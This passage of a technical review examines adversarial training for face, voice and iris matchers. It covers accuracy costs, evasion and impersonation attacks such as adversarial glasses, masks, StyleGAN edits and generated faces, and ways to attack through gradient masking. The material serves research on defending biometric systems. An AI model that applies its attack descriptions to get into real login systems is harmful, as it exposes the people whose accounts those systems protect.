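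At eight grey levels, the budget used in training, the failure rate must be between 8.7% and 50%, and the median can't narrow that range. The median also gives no information about the weakest pairs, which matter most if an attacker can choose among many accounts. Two networks could both have a median of ten grey levels even if many pairs failed at two grey levels in one network and none did in the other.

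The figures also depend on the threshold, which Yang and colleagues set to maximise accuracy on LFW. A login system would use a stricter threshold, which would make impersonation harder and evasion easier than in the table.

### The cost to ordinary users

The drop in accuracy from 99.6% to 91.3% means about 22 times as many errors, because the error rate rises from 0.4% to 8.7%. On the 6,000 LFW pairs, wrong decisions increase from 24 to 522.

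The baseline in this comparison is the undefended network with the ordinary classification loss, and the two networks may differ in more than adversarial training. Neither the paper nor its appendix specifies the architecture of the adversarially trained networks or the training data of the undefended ones. If the undefended networks had more or better data, adversarial training accounts for only part of the loss of accuracy. It probably still accounts for most of it, because the PGD-trained network's error rate is almost five times that of the least accurate of the 15 undefended networks, which is 1.8%.

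A stricter threshold would reject more genuine users. Mahmoudifar's undefended matcher, which had a similar error rate at its balanced threshold, rejected 17.9% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 1%. The PGD-trained network would probably reject a similar share at that setting. It would reject more at an FMR of one in 10,000, where NIST recommends rejecting fewer than 5% of genuine pairs.

A rough calculation shows how common attacks would have to be for the training to reduce the total number of errors. Suppose that a share q of all attempts are white-box attacks with a budget of eight grey levels. Practically all of these succeed against an undefended network, as Li and Shao found. Let a be the percentage that succeed against the PGD-trained network, which is between 8.7 and 50. Training adds 8.3 percentage points of errors on the remaining attempts, so the two networks make equally many errors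 when

8.3 × (1 − q) = (100 − a) × q

This gives a q of 8% if a is 8.7 and 14% if a is 50. Attackers would have to make at least one in twelve attempts before the trained network made fewer errors overall. An operator who considers a successful impersonation much worse than a false rejection would prefer the trained network at a lower q. But the trained network probably also lets in more ordinary strangers at this threshold, which the same operator would count against it.

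Researchers still use these 2020 networks as examples of robust face matchers. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tested adversarially trained models from Yang and colleagues' library. Its experiments included a threshold with an FMR of 0.1%, which is closer to practical use than the threshold that maximizes accuracy.

Newer training methods may cause smaller performance losses, at least for small perturbations. Kira and colleagues' anchored fine-tuning kept the drop below five points on their validation photographs, though the task was place recognition, not biometrics.

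### Recognising 251 voices

Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, trained a small network to recognise 251 speakers from recordings of people reading aloud. The attacks changed the sound wave directly, with an ε of 0.002. The speech had about 1,000 times the power of the perturbation.

The table gives the share of test recordings that each network assigned to the right speaker. Lipschitz regularisation penalises outputs that change too much when the input changes a little. The two Carlini-Wagner attacks search for a small change that makes a wrong speaker score highest.

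| Training | Unaltered | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞ | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 25% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM | 82% | 20% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Lipschitz regularisation | 96% | 44% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 92% | 73% | 58% | 43% | 9% |

PGD training raised accuracy under the 100-step attack by 43 points and lowered it on unaltered recordings by two. FGSM training, which did worst, lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings by 12 points and left the network less accurate than the undefended one under FGSM, the attack used in training.

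Jati and colleagues also tried adding random noise of the same strength to the training recordings. Accuracy under PGD stayed at zero, and accuracy under FGSM fell from 25% to 17%. The benefit of PGD training therefore comes from searching for harmful perturbations, not just from training on noisy speech.

The attack in the last column has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that works and can keep enlarging the perturbation, so low accuracy is to be expected even from a fairly robust network. Jati and colleagues suggest that the 9% may be the result of training only on ℓ∞ perturbations, but the figure alone doesn't show that PGD training failed. A better measure would be how much larger the perturbation has to be after training. Yang and colleagues found that fooling their PGD-trained face network took about three times the ℓ2 perturbation needed for the undefended network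 with the same loss, compared with six to seven times in ℓ∞. Protection therefore carried over to ℓ2 attacks on faces, but it was much weaker.

### How much depends on the training run

Pal and colleagues, from the same research group, repeated the experiment with the same speakers, kind of network and ε. They trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 30, and changed the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters.

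| Experiment | Unaltered, ordinary training | Unaltered, PGD training | Under PGD, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jati and colleagues | 94% | 92% | 43% (100 steps) |
| Pal and colleagues | 99.6% | 97.3% | 75.6% (40 steps) |

The number of attack steps explains little of the difference, because Pal and colleagues' network performed about equally well against attacks of 10 to 100 steps. The new schedule and optimiser seem to have added about 30 points of robust accuracy to the same defence. Pal and colleagues' own method, which combines three losses to create the training perturbations, added another 3.3 points. Comparisons between defences from different papers may therefore mostly reflect how well each team trained its networks.

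The loss from adversarial training also looks larger when the baseline is better trained. Accuracy on unaltered recordings falls by about two percentage points in both experiments, but the error rate rises from 6% to 8% in the first and from 0.45% to 2.7%, a factor of six, in the second. The added errors are less noticeable in the first because its poorly trained baseline already makes many.

### Larger budgets for voices

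Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, measured how the losses from adversarial training grow with the perturbation budget used in training. They took a network trained on 6,114 speakers, fine-tuned it to recognise 40 others, and tested it on 1,283 recordings. Budgets are given for sound waves with values between −1 and 1, and the attack is the basic iterative method.

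| PGD training budget | Unaltered | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.4% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 98.8% | 97.5% | 55.9% | 0.8% |
| 0.001 | 97.2% | 96.7% | 90.3% | 19.8% |
| 0.01 | 70.9% | 71.1% | 66.9% | 39.2% |
| Random, 0 to 0.01 | 75.5% | 75.8% | 72.7% | 39.4% |

Training with a perturbation budget of 0.001 is worthwhile here. It raises accuracy under an attack of the same size from 2.3% to 90.3% and lowers accuracy on clean speech by 2.8 points. Training with ten times that budget lowers accuracy on clean speech by another 26 points and raises it by only 19 points against the strongest attack. It also makes the network less accurate against the two weaker attacks, because the network now misidentifies 29% of recordings even without an attack.

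Joshi and colleagues call the loss at larger budgets unacceptable. PGD training with a budget above 0.01 did not converge. Varying the budget at random during training recovered only 4.6 points of clean accuracy.

After FGSM training at an even larger budget, 0.1, the network recognised the speaker in 46.4% of unaltered recordings but in 96.1% of recordings under an FGSM attack of the same size. It had apparently learned to identify speakers from the perturbation, which can reveal who is speaking because FGSM computes it from the correct label.

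### Identification is easier to protect than verification

All these speaker results concern identification, in which the network picks one person from a fixed list of people in its training data. A matcher performs verification, and the same attack can affect the two tasks very differently.

Joshi and colleagues tested undefended networks on both identification and verification. At an ε of 0.0001, the iterative attack left 83.4% of identifications correct, but it raised the verification EER from 2.2% to 48.9%, which is hardly better than guessing. One reason for the difference may be that an attacker in the identification test has to make another of the 40 known voices outscore the right one, and fine-tuning has pushed these voices far apart. In verification, the score only has to cross a threshold, and the network has had no training on the people involved.

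Defences may also harm performance on unaltered recordings more in verification than in identification. One of Joshi and colleagues' defences adds random noise to a recording and then resynthesises the speech. At the same noise level, identification accuracy on unaltered recordings was still 97.1%, but the verification EER rose to 21.3%.

They did not test adversarial training in verification, because attacks there take much more computation and they tested only their best defences. They mention that Wang, Guo and colleagues applied FGSM training to speaker verification in 2019, but they consider that study's tests of robustness limited. The gains of 43 and 76 points therefore do not show how much PGD training would help a voice login.

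Newer speaker matchers are no safer without a defence. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026), a 50-step PGD attack raised the EERs of four undefended networks from between 0.2% and 1.25% to between 58.7% and 70.6%. An EER above 50% means that two recordings of the same person tend to score lower than recordings of two different people. The paper's defence cleans the recording before the comparison and leaves the matcher unchanged.

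### Eyes and irises

There is much less evidence for other traits. *ABRobOcular* compares nine defences against white-box attacks on matchers that use the eye region. Its best headline result came from Strip Augmentation, which reduced the success of attacks such as the basic iterative method by up to 92%, but this is a new form of data augmentation, not adversarial training.

Adversarial training can't be used on older iris matchers with fixed filters, because the filters have no parameters to learn. An operator would first have to replace the filters with a neural network.

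### The cost in image classification

Researchers have trained many more robust image classifiers than robust matchers, so the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training is easier to estimate for classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking, with that of ordinary networks.

The fairest comparison for an adversarially trained network is an ordinary network with the same architecture, which was available for 90 of the adversarially trained networks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

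| Test | Budget | Networks compared | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 grey levels | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in ℓ2 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 grey levels | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4 grey levels | 30 | 8.5 points |

The true loss of accuracy on ImageNet may be somewhat larger, because Bunzel used the accuracy that ordinary networks reached with their original training recipes, and better recipes now exist.

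Yang and colleagues' PGD-trained face network is 8.3 points less accurate than its undefended counterpart, a loss close to the averages for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But it makes 22 times as many errors, because the undefended network makes so few. By comparison, errors roughly triple on CIFAR-10. A typical ordinary network in the ImageNet comparison is wrong on about 17% of the photographs, so an 8.5-point loss means 1.5 times as many errors.

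The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the collection was 93.6% accurate on unaltered images and 75.3% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The best ordinary network was 99.5% accurate on unaltered images, so the robust network made about 13 times as many errors on them.

### Do larger networks or more data reduce the cost?

The gap in clean accuracy between robust networks and the best ordinary ones has narrowed. The robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 averaged 62.6%, 25 points below the best ordinary network of that year. Those from 2024, the newest in the collection, averaged 77.4%, 13.7 points below the best ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the gap shrank from 12.4 to 8.1 points over the same period.

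Extra training data can't explain the progress on ImageNet, because 29 of the 30 robust networks used only the standard training set. Better architectures and training methods are more likely causes. But a better architecture also raises the accuracy of an ordinary network, so the narrowing gap does not prove that adversarial training itself now reduces accuracy less. Extra data may have helped on CIFAR-10, where about a quarter of the robust networks used it, but Bunzel does not separate its effect from that of network size.

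In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) provide a cleaner test of the effect of network size. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, and a much larger one, WideResNet-28-10, on the same images from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with and without PGD training at eight grey levels.

| Images | Network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, PGD training | Points lost | Under attack, PGD training |
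|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small | 95.1% | 84.1% | 11.0 | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | large | 95.4% | 86.4% | 9.0 | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | small | 75.4% | 55.6% | 19.8 | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | large | 78.4% | 60.2% | 18.1 | 23.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | small | 60.4% | 51.5% | 8.9 | 36.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | large | 69.8% | 59.8% | 10.0 | 39.6% |

The larger network is more accurate in every row, both on clean images and under attack. But the accuracy lost to adversarial training shrinks by only about two points on the two CIFAR sets and grows by about one on Tiny-ImageNet. An operator who can run a larger network should expect better accuracy overall, but still a substantial loss compared with training the same network normally.

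Reducing the training budget preserves much more clean accuracy, but it also weakens protection. The small network on CIFAR-10 loses 2.0 points of clean accuracy when trained at a budget of one grey level, 4.0 at two, 6.6 at four and 11.0 at eight. Under an attack of eight grey levels, the network trained at one grey level is only 20.5% accurate, compared with 43.1% for the network trained at eight.

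Hou and Liu also built a network that seems to avoid this choice by taking the expected attack budget as a second input and adjusting its internal features to match. On CIFAR-10, the small version was 93.9% accurate on clean images with the budget set to zero, and 45.2% accurate under attacks of eight grey levels with it set to eight. Both results assume that the setting matches the attack, but the operator of a login system cannot know in advance whether someone has altered a photograph. An operator who uses one setting for every photograph, such as zero to spare ordinary users, therefore cannot get both accuracies.

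## Attacks that the training did not include

Most of the gains reported so far were measured against the same kind of perturbation used in training. An attacker who puts on patterned glasses, edits the apparent age of a face or generates a new face is not limited to changing each pixel by at most eight grey levels. Training only with PGD helps much less against such attacks, and sometimes not at all. Adding the new attack to the training helps against that attack and often against similar ones, but there is little evidence of wider protection.

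### What a small pixel budget leaves out

The loss in PGD training covers only a box around each training photograph, in which every value lies within ε of the original. Some protection remains outside the box, but it fades quickly, as it did for the speaker networks of Joshi and colleagues under attacks at ten times the ε used in training. Protection also weakens when the attack uses a different norm, as in the ℓ2 results for faces and voices.

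A pair of glasses lies much further outside the box. Frames that cover 6.5% of a 112 × 112 colour crop contain about 2,450 of its 37,632 values. The attacker may set each of these to anything from 0 to 255, a change of up to 32 times the training budget, and leaves the rest of the picture alone. If the network were linear and every pixel had the same influence, the frames could move the score about as far as an all-over change of eight grey levels:

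all-over change: 37,632 × 8 ≈ 301,000  
frames: 2,450 × 127 ≈ 311,000

The figure of 127 is the average distance a value can move in the direction the attacker wants, if the original values are spread evenly over the range. A network trained to resist the first change might then resist the second. But frames surround the eyes, which probably influence the score more than the average pixel. A real network is also not linear over changes of a hundred grey levels, and PGD training at eight grey levels never includes changes that large.

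Turning the head moves every edge in the picture. A pixel that showed dark hair may now show bright skin, so the new picture is far outside the box even though a person sees the same face. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, search for such changes with PGD. They use StyleGAN, a network that generates a face from a list of 512 numbers called a latent code, and five known directions in the space of these codes, for pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. The attacker chooses how far to move along each direction, subject to

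(δ₁/ε₁)² + (δ₂/ε₂)² + … + (δ₅/ε₅)² ≤ 1

Each attribute has its own limit εᵢ because a unit of pose and a unit of age are not comparable. The attack works like ordinary PGD, except that it projects the point back into an ellipsoid instead of a box. It searches over only five numbers, but each can alter nearly every pixel.

### Eyeglasses, stickers and masks

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested PGD-trained networks against adversarial eyeglass frames. The networks identified ten people, and an attacker with full access to them tried to make them misidentify people. The best network was trained on perturbations of up to eight grey levels. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was less than 70%, about 20 points below the original network's. Under a long enough attack, its accuracy fell below 40%. Guessing would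 give about 10%, so the training helped somewhat, but the attack still succeeded on most photographs.

Strengthening the training attack did not solve the problem. Training with 50 PGD steps instead of seven made a negligible difference. Training failed to make progress with a budget of 16 grey levels, so Wu and colleagues also tried raising the budget in stages, up to 32. This preserved more accuracy on unaltered photographs but left the networks far less robust to the frames. The networks did much better against the ℓ∞ attacks they had trained on, which suggests that the training worked but taught them to resist the wrong kind of change.

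Wu and colleagues therefore changed the training attack. Their defence against occlusion attacks (DOA) places a fixed-size rectangle on the picture and fills it with an adversarial pattern that may change each pixel value by up to 255. According to *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the attack first picks a damaging position from a set of candidates, then keeps the rectangle there and optimises its contents. The paper reports that DOA improved a face classifier's robustness to eyeglass frames by 80%, so the protection carried over to an occlusion that is not rectangular.

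Tong and colleagues found that DOA fails against face masks printed with an adversarial pattern. Cloth can't hold a fine printed pattern, so their attack chooses the colours of a coarse grid and warps the grid to fit the lower face. They also found that masks were usually more potent than other attacks, even against adversarially trained models. Two of the researchers, Tong and Vorobeychik, had also helped to develop DOA.

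The 80% gain also came from a classifier with a fixed list of people. Tong and colleagues found that matchers were more vulnerable than such classifiers under several types of attack, so a login system may gain less. Both studies used accessories drawn onto digital images. Having to wear them in front of a sensor would make the attack harder.

### A competition with undisclosed attacks

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition at a biometrics conference that tested defences against attacks the entrants could not prepare for in detail. The organisers gave the teams clean photographs from two public collections, CelebA and LFW, and versions altered by ten attack methods. The final test used a private set of good-quality photographs similar to those in visa applications, with 11,000 genuine pairs and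 100,000 impostor pairs. From this set, the organisers made 44,000 evasion attempts and 220,000 impersonation attempts.

The organisers computed all the gradient attacks on a public ArcFace model that was not part of the test, so these were transfer attacks. SI-FGSM averages gradients over several scaled copies of the image so that the perturbation transfers better, and PI-FGSM concentrates the perturbation in patches. The other two methods use no gradients. One draws a grid of black lines over the face, and the other alters the most significant bits of the pixel values. Only PI-FGSM was among the ten methods that the teams had seen.

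Four entries competed on resilience, meaning accurate matching under attack. The winner, Team-Roma, blurred each picture slightly before passing it to a FaceNet model. A team called Gradient Ascent submitted two versions of a system that first repairs the picture with an image restoration network. SaeidUCC submitted the fourth entry, a matcher trained with PGD. The table gives the equal error rates (EERs).

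| Test | Blur | Restoration, first version | Restoration, second version | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.1% | 12.9% | 13.1% | 39.2% |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 4.5% | 12.5% | 12.7% | 41.2% |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 7.1% | 13.0% | 13.4% | 41.1% |
| Evasion, SI-FGSM | 6.5% | 15.0% | 15.4% | 39.8% |
| Evasion, PI-FGSM | 11.7% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 39.7% |
| Evasion, grid | 24.2% | 30.1% | 30.4% | 42.8% |
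| Evasion, altered bits | 22.9% | 50.7% | 50.6% | 55.5% |

The PGD-trained matcher had an EER of 39.2% before any attack, and guessing gives 50%. The gradient attacks raised its EER by two points at most, but it already recognised so few people that this small increase is not evidence of robustness. About 47% of the gradient-based impersonation attempts succeeded against it, compared with 6% and 20% against the winner.

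The result is weak evidence about PGD training in general. The PGD-trained face networks of Yang and colleagues were wrong on 9% to 15% of LFW pairs, so the method does not always produce an EER near 40%. The competing systems also differed in many ways besides their defences. The organisers state that every model was trained only on the data provided, yet they describe the winner's FaceNet as pretrained on CASIA-WebFace. That pretraining may explain much of its lead on unaltered pairs.

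Blurring worked well against SI-FGSM because it smooths away fine patterns before the image reaches the network. However, these attacks were computed without the blur, and an attacker who knew about it could include it in the gradient computation.

The two attacks without gradients worked against every entry. Evasion with the grid succeeded on 54% to 73% of the pairs, and altering the bits succeeded on 82% to almost 100%. Flipping the highest bit of a pixel value changes it by 128 grey levels, which is far outside any budget used in adversarial training. Both changes are easy to see, and a login system could reject such pictures for poor quality. The organisers used these two attacks only for evasion, so the results don't show that an impostor could get in this way.

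Tremoço and colleagues rank the entries by a robustness score, (1 − EER) × (1 − attack success rate). On the grid attack, the PGD-trained matcher had the highest score, 26.4%, compared with 21.9% for the winner. It was much worse at telling people apart, with an EER of 43% in that test compared with the winner's 24%, but it scored higher because its attack success rate was lower.

The competition's second track, for detectors that flag altered pictures, showed a similar gap. The top detectors recognised the gradient attacks and the altered bits almost perfectly, including methods absent from their training, but did worse on the grid. One detector's AUC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.989 overall but only 0.773 on the grid.

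### Edits of age, pose and lighting

The newest adversarial training scheme for faces, from September 2026, deals with changes that keep the picture realistic. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, first built an attack called BoundStyle. It finds the latent code l from which a StyleGAN generator G reproduces the attacker's photograph, then looks for a small change to the code that lowers the similarity to the enrolled photograph r:

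choose δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ β to make s(G(l + δ), r) as small as possible

Unlike the attack of Pérez and colleagues, BoundStyle can move in any direction in the latent space. Shapira and colleagues analysed the changes it produced and found that the main directions corresponded to ageing, lighting and nose shape, a younger appearance, head pose, and face width.

Their training scheme, StyleAT, fine-tunes a released face network on three versions of each photograph: the original, an edited version from a short three-step run of BoundStyle, and the edited version after a two-step PGD attack that perturbs it by up to 24 grey levels. Each version has its own triplet loss, in which the negative is the most similar stranger in the batch after the attack. The total loss is a weighted sum of the three, with weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 for a ResNet.

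The table shows how many genuine pairs this network accepted at an FMR of 1%. The attacker had full access to the network and its defence. DiffPrivate is a different editing attack, built on a diffusion model, and StyleAT does not train on it. Its strength of 5 is on its own scale.

| Photographs | Training | No attack | BoundStyle, β = 1 | BoundStyle, β = 2 | BoundStyle, β = 3 | DiffPrivate, 5 |
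|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | ordinary | 99.1% | 93.5% | 70.8% | 39.5% | 41.7% |
| LFW | DOA | 99.1% | 94.9% | 69.4% | 35.4% | 54.6% |
| LFW | StyleAT | 99.5% | 97.7% | 84.3% | 50.7% | 54.2% |
| VGG-Face | ordinary | 100% | 84.0% | 59.6% | 34.6% | 22.6% |
| VGG-Face | DOA | 99.4% | 82.7% | 55.8% | 28.9% | 27.1% |
| VGG-Face | StyleAT | 100% | 88.5% | 65.4% | 35.3% | 27.7% |

StyleAT does not measurably reduce accuracy on unaltered pairs, unlike the PGD training used on face networks in 2020. On LFW, it raises the share of pairs accepted under BoundStyle by 13.5 points at β = 2. The gains on VGG-Face are smaller, and at β = 3 the network performs barely better than the undefended one.

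The test has only 216 genuine pairs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face, so the gain of 5.8 points on VGG-Face at β = 2 amounts to nine pairs. The threshold is also loose. At the FMR of one in 10,000 that NIST requires, evasion would be easier and all the rates under attack would probably be lower.

All the attacks aim at evasion, so the results do not show whether an impostor could use such edits to pass as someone else. Shapira and colleagues chose evasion because they expect it to be harder to defend against, but training a matcher to accept heavily edited faces could plausibly make impersonation easier. The researchers also asked 181 people to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. People were right about 85% of the time on unaltered pairs, but for genuine pairs edited with BoundStyle this fell to 64.8% at β = 1, 48.2% at β = 2 and 33.2% at β = 3. The StyleAT network accepts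 84% of the LFW pairs at β = 2, where people recognised fewer than half of the edited pairs they saw. The network still tells ordinary strangers apart at an FMR of 1%, but nobody has tested it on strangers whose faces an attacker has edited to match the victim's.

The experiment also shows that pixel-level training does little against these edits. Shapira and colleagues trained the network with and without the PGD-perturbed images and tested both versions on LFW. Adding the images changed accuracy under BoundStyle by between −1.2 and +0.9 points, depending on β, and raised accuracy under DiffPrivate by as much as 9.3 points. DiffPrivate leaves a fine pixel pattern along with its visible edits, which is why filters such as JPEG compression weaken it. The training evidently helped against that pattern but not against the edits.

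That comparison measures what PGD images add to a network already trained on edits. Shapira and colleagues did not train a network on PGD images alone, but they point to DOA as a close substitute because it also includes no edits. DOA made the network worse against BoundStyle at most attack strengths, by up to six points. The substitute is imperfect because DOA uses a large patch, while PGD adds a faint pattern across the whole image, but both results suggest that robustness to either does not extend to changes of age or pose.

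### Faces that nobody perturbed

Some attacks generate a new face instead of altering a photograph of the attacker. The attack in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* produces a face that looks different from the victim, for instance of another gender, but matches the victim's embedding. A perturbation budget doesn't apply, because there is no original image to compare the generated face with.

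The attacker collects many faces that share an attribute, such as being male, and finds the 100 directions in which their embeddings vary most. Combinations of these directions tend to correspond to male faces. The attacker then projects the victim's embedding onto this smaller space, scales the result to length one, and uses a second network to turn it back into a picture. For a random embedding of d numbers and a space of k directions, the average squared cosine between the embedding and its projection is

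k / d

With k = 100 and d = 512, the typical cosine is about √(100/512) = 0.44. Many matchers set their acceptance threshold at 0.34 or lower, so they accept the generated face.

That version works on the attacker's own network, and the attacker can try the resulting faces on another matcher as a transfer attack. In a second version, the attacker submits 100 prepared faces to the target and uses their similarity scores against the victim to build the face. This succeeded in up to 99% of attempts against Amazon's face comparison service at its default threshold.

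The paper also tested four adversarially trained networks from Yang and colleagues' library, and Paik and colleagues' certified network, which has a guarantee against small perturbations. The ranges in the table cover five versions of the attack, each generating faces of one gender or ethnic group. The last two columns use a looser threshold, which maximises accuracy on LFW.

| Network | Genuine pairs accepted at FMR 0.1% | Score-based attack, FMR 0.1% | Transfer attack, FMR 0.1% | FMR at loose threshold | Transfer attack, loose threshold |
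|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ArcFace loss | 38.9% | 0% | 0.5% to 4.0% | 7.2% | 9.3% to 39.7% |
| PGD, CosFace loss | 28.5% | 0% | 0.2% to 1.2% | 9.7% | 6.9% to 22.4% |
| TRADES, ArcFace loss | 12.8% | 0% | 0.9% to 12.2% | 16.6% | 47.1% to 82.6% |
| TRADES, CosFace loss | 51.9% | 0% | 0.4% to 2.2% | 8.7% | 4.1% to 19.7% |
| Certified | 84.0% | 75.7% to 91.2% | 11.6% to 39.3% | 3.2% | 31.7% to 67.3% |

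At the strict threshold, the adversarially trained networks stopped the score-based attack completely and most of the transfer attacks, but they also rejected between 48% and 87% of genuine pairs. A matcher that rejects so many genuine pairs will also reject most generated faces. At the looser threshold, the networks accepted more genuine pairs, and the transfer attack succeeded much more often.

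Despite the zeros for the score-based attack, an attacker who has the scores could ignore them and run the transfer attack, which sometimes works. The paper's explanation for the zeros is that adversarial training changes the scale of the scores. The adversarially trained networks need thresholds between 0.48 and 0.92 for an FMR of 0.1%, compared with 0.23 for the certified network, so their scores are on the wrong scale for an attack built on an ordinary network. Against commercial services, the attack first converts the service's scores to the attacker's own scale, and a similar conversion might restore some of its success here.

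The certified network's result is easier to interpret because the network still accepted 84% of genuine pairs. The attack does not break the network's guarantee, because the generated face is a different picture, far from any photograph the guarantee covers.

Another remedy in the paper is to train the matcher with a loss that pulls embeddings into tighter groups, which allowed a prototype to use a higher threshold. Between 3% and 16% of generated faces matched their targets on the prototype, compared with at least 97% on two ordinary networks. The prototype's training included no adversarial images.

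### Training on several kinds of attack

Engineers can respond to all of this by adding the missing attacks to the training. With K kinds of attack, each allowed its own set of changes Δₖ, the training would minimise the average of

max over k = 1, …, K of [ max over δ in Δₖ of L(θ; x changed by δ, y) ]

so that each update uses whichever attack does the most damage. The obvious drawback is computing time. An update that runs three nine-step attacks and trains on the worst takes about 28 forward and backward passes, nearly three times as many as with one attack.

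*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), which covers image models in general, describes two schemes that require less computation. Stochastic adversarial training picks one kind of attack at random for each update, with fixed probabilities. E-AT adjusts the probabilities during training so that the network trains more often on the attacks it currently resists least. Each update then takes about as much computation as training on a single attack, although E-AT's overhead grows when there are many kinds. The paper also notes that robustness to one kind of attack can reduce robustness to another, and that networks trained from scratch often fail to achieve both, so engineers commonly fine-tune an existing network instead.

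StyleAT is the best evidence that the approach can work on faces. It fine-tunes on two kinds of attack, and the PGD images helped against DiffPrivate while lowering resistance to BoundStyle by at most about one point. StyleAT also improved resistance to DiffPrivate on both photo collections without training on that attack. By contrast, DOA, which trains on patches, lowered resistance to BoundStyle. Whether two kinds of robustness conflict seems to depend on the pair, and researchers have tested only a few pairs on matchers.

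The computing time needed to train against an attack depends heavily on the attack. Each StyleAT training run took about four days on eight graphics processors, after roughly nine processor-days of preparation, and finding good settings took several runs. This was possible because even the full version of BoundStyle needs only about eight seconds per picture, while DiffPrivate needs 79. Running DiffPrivate on all 52,269 training pairs for eight epochs would take about 380 processor-days, so an operator would probably leave it out of training.

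An operator also has to think of an attack before training on it. Training on a broad category of attacks can help, but training on rectangles protected against glasses and failed against masks. Kilany and Mahfouz already list attacks on face recognition that use physical accessories, evolutionary search without gradients and several kinds of generated image. Generated faces do not fit the formula above, because they are not changed versions of a training photograph x. A trainer could instead use them as especially difficult impostors in a triplet loss, but would have to generate new ones as the network's embeddings change.

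## How a weak test can overstate robustness

When one attack on a matcher fails, another may still succeed on the same photograph within the same budget. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. The smallest successful budgets that Yang and colleagues measured are also upper bounds, because a better attack might need less.

Running several attacks gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, provided the experimenter counts a pair as broken if any attack flips its decision. This is the right count because an attacker needs only one method that works. If FGSM flips the decision on 20 of 100 pairs and PGD flips 35, including 18 of those 20, together they break 37. Robust accuracy is then at most 63%, compared with the 65% bound from PGD alone. A third attack might lower this bound further.

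### When the gradient misleads the attacker

Some defences make FGSM and PGD fail without making the matcher any safer. With gradient masking, the gradient no longer points towards harmful perturbations, even though they still exist within the attack budget.

A made-up matcher shows how little it takes. Instead of the similarity score s, it outputs a confidence

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−400(s − τ)))

and accepts a pair if c is at least 0.5. This is the same rule as s ≥ τ, so every decision stays the same. But for an impostor pair that scores 0.30 below the threshold, the gradient of c with respect to s is about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. FGSM then returns the photograph unchanged, and PGD returns it with nothing but the random noise from its starting point. The matcher appears perfectly robust until the attacker uses s instead of c.

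*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published image classifier whose class scores were so large that the gradient was zero for almost every pixel. As a result, 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions, made the attack far more effective.

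Gradient masking can also arise during training, as in catastrophic overfitting. PGD usually reveals this failure, but may fail to if its steps are too small or too few.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can make the gradient unreliable. It may contain an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding. It may make random choices, so that the gradient differs each time. Or it may run a long chain of computations, through which the gradient becomes extremely small or large. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on one of these effects. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

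Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two exceptions. A network trained this way was still 47% accurate on small photographs altered by about eight grey levels, and Athalye and colleagues believe that this training does not mask gradients.

### Attacking through a preprocessing step

Many of the broken defences apply a preprocessing step t to the image, so the matcher computes s(t(x), r). A non-adaptive attack ignores t when computing its perturbation, while an adaptive attack accounts for it.

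Gradients are easy to compute through a smooth operation, such as the winning team's blur in the 2025 face recognition competition, because backpropagation can pass through it like any other layer.

Rounding pixel values hides from the attacker which direction to move them, but doesn't reduce how far the attacker can move the image. Reducing colours to 4 bits leaves 16 values per channel, 17 grey levels apart if evenly spaced. A pixel value of 100 rounds to 102, and still does after a tiny change, so the gradient is zero. But if the attacker lowers the pixel by eight levels, to 92, it rounds to 85. With a budget of eight levels, about 8/17 of all values can cross a rounding boundary in the desired direction, and each of those jumps by 17, so the average change is still eight levels.

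Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real preprocessing on the way forward but replaces it with a smooth approximation on the way back. If t(x) looks much like x, the simplest approximation is to treat t as if it changed nothing:

∇ₓ s(t(x), r) ≈ the gradient of s(z, r) with respect to z, at z = t(x)

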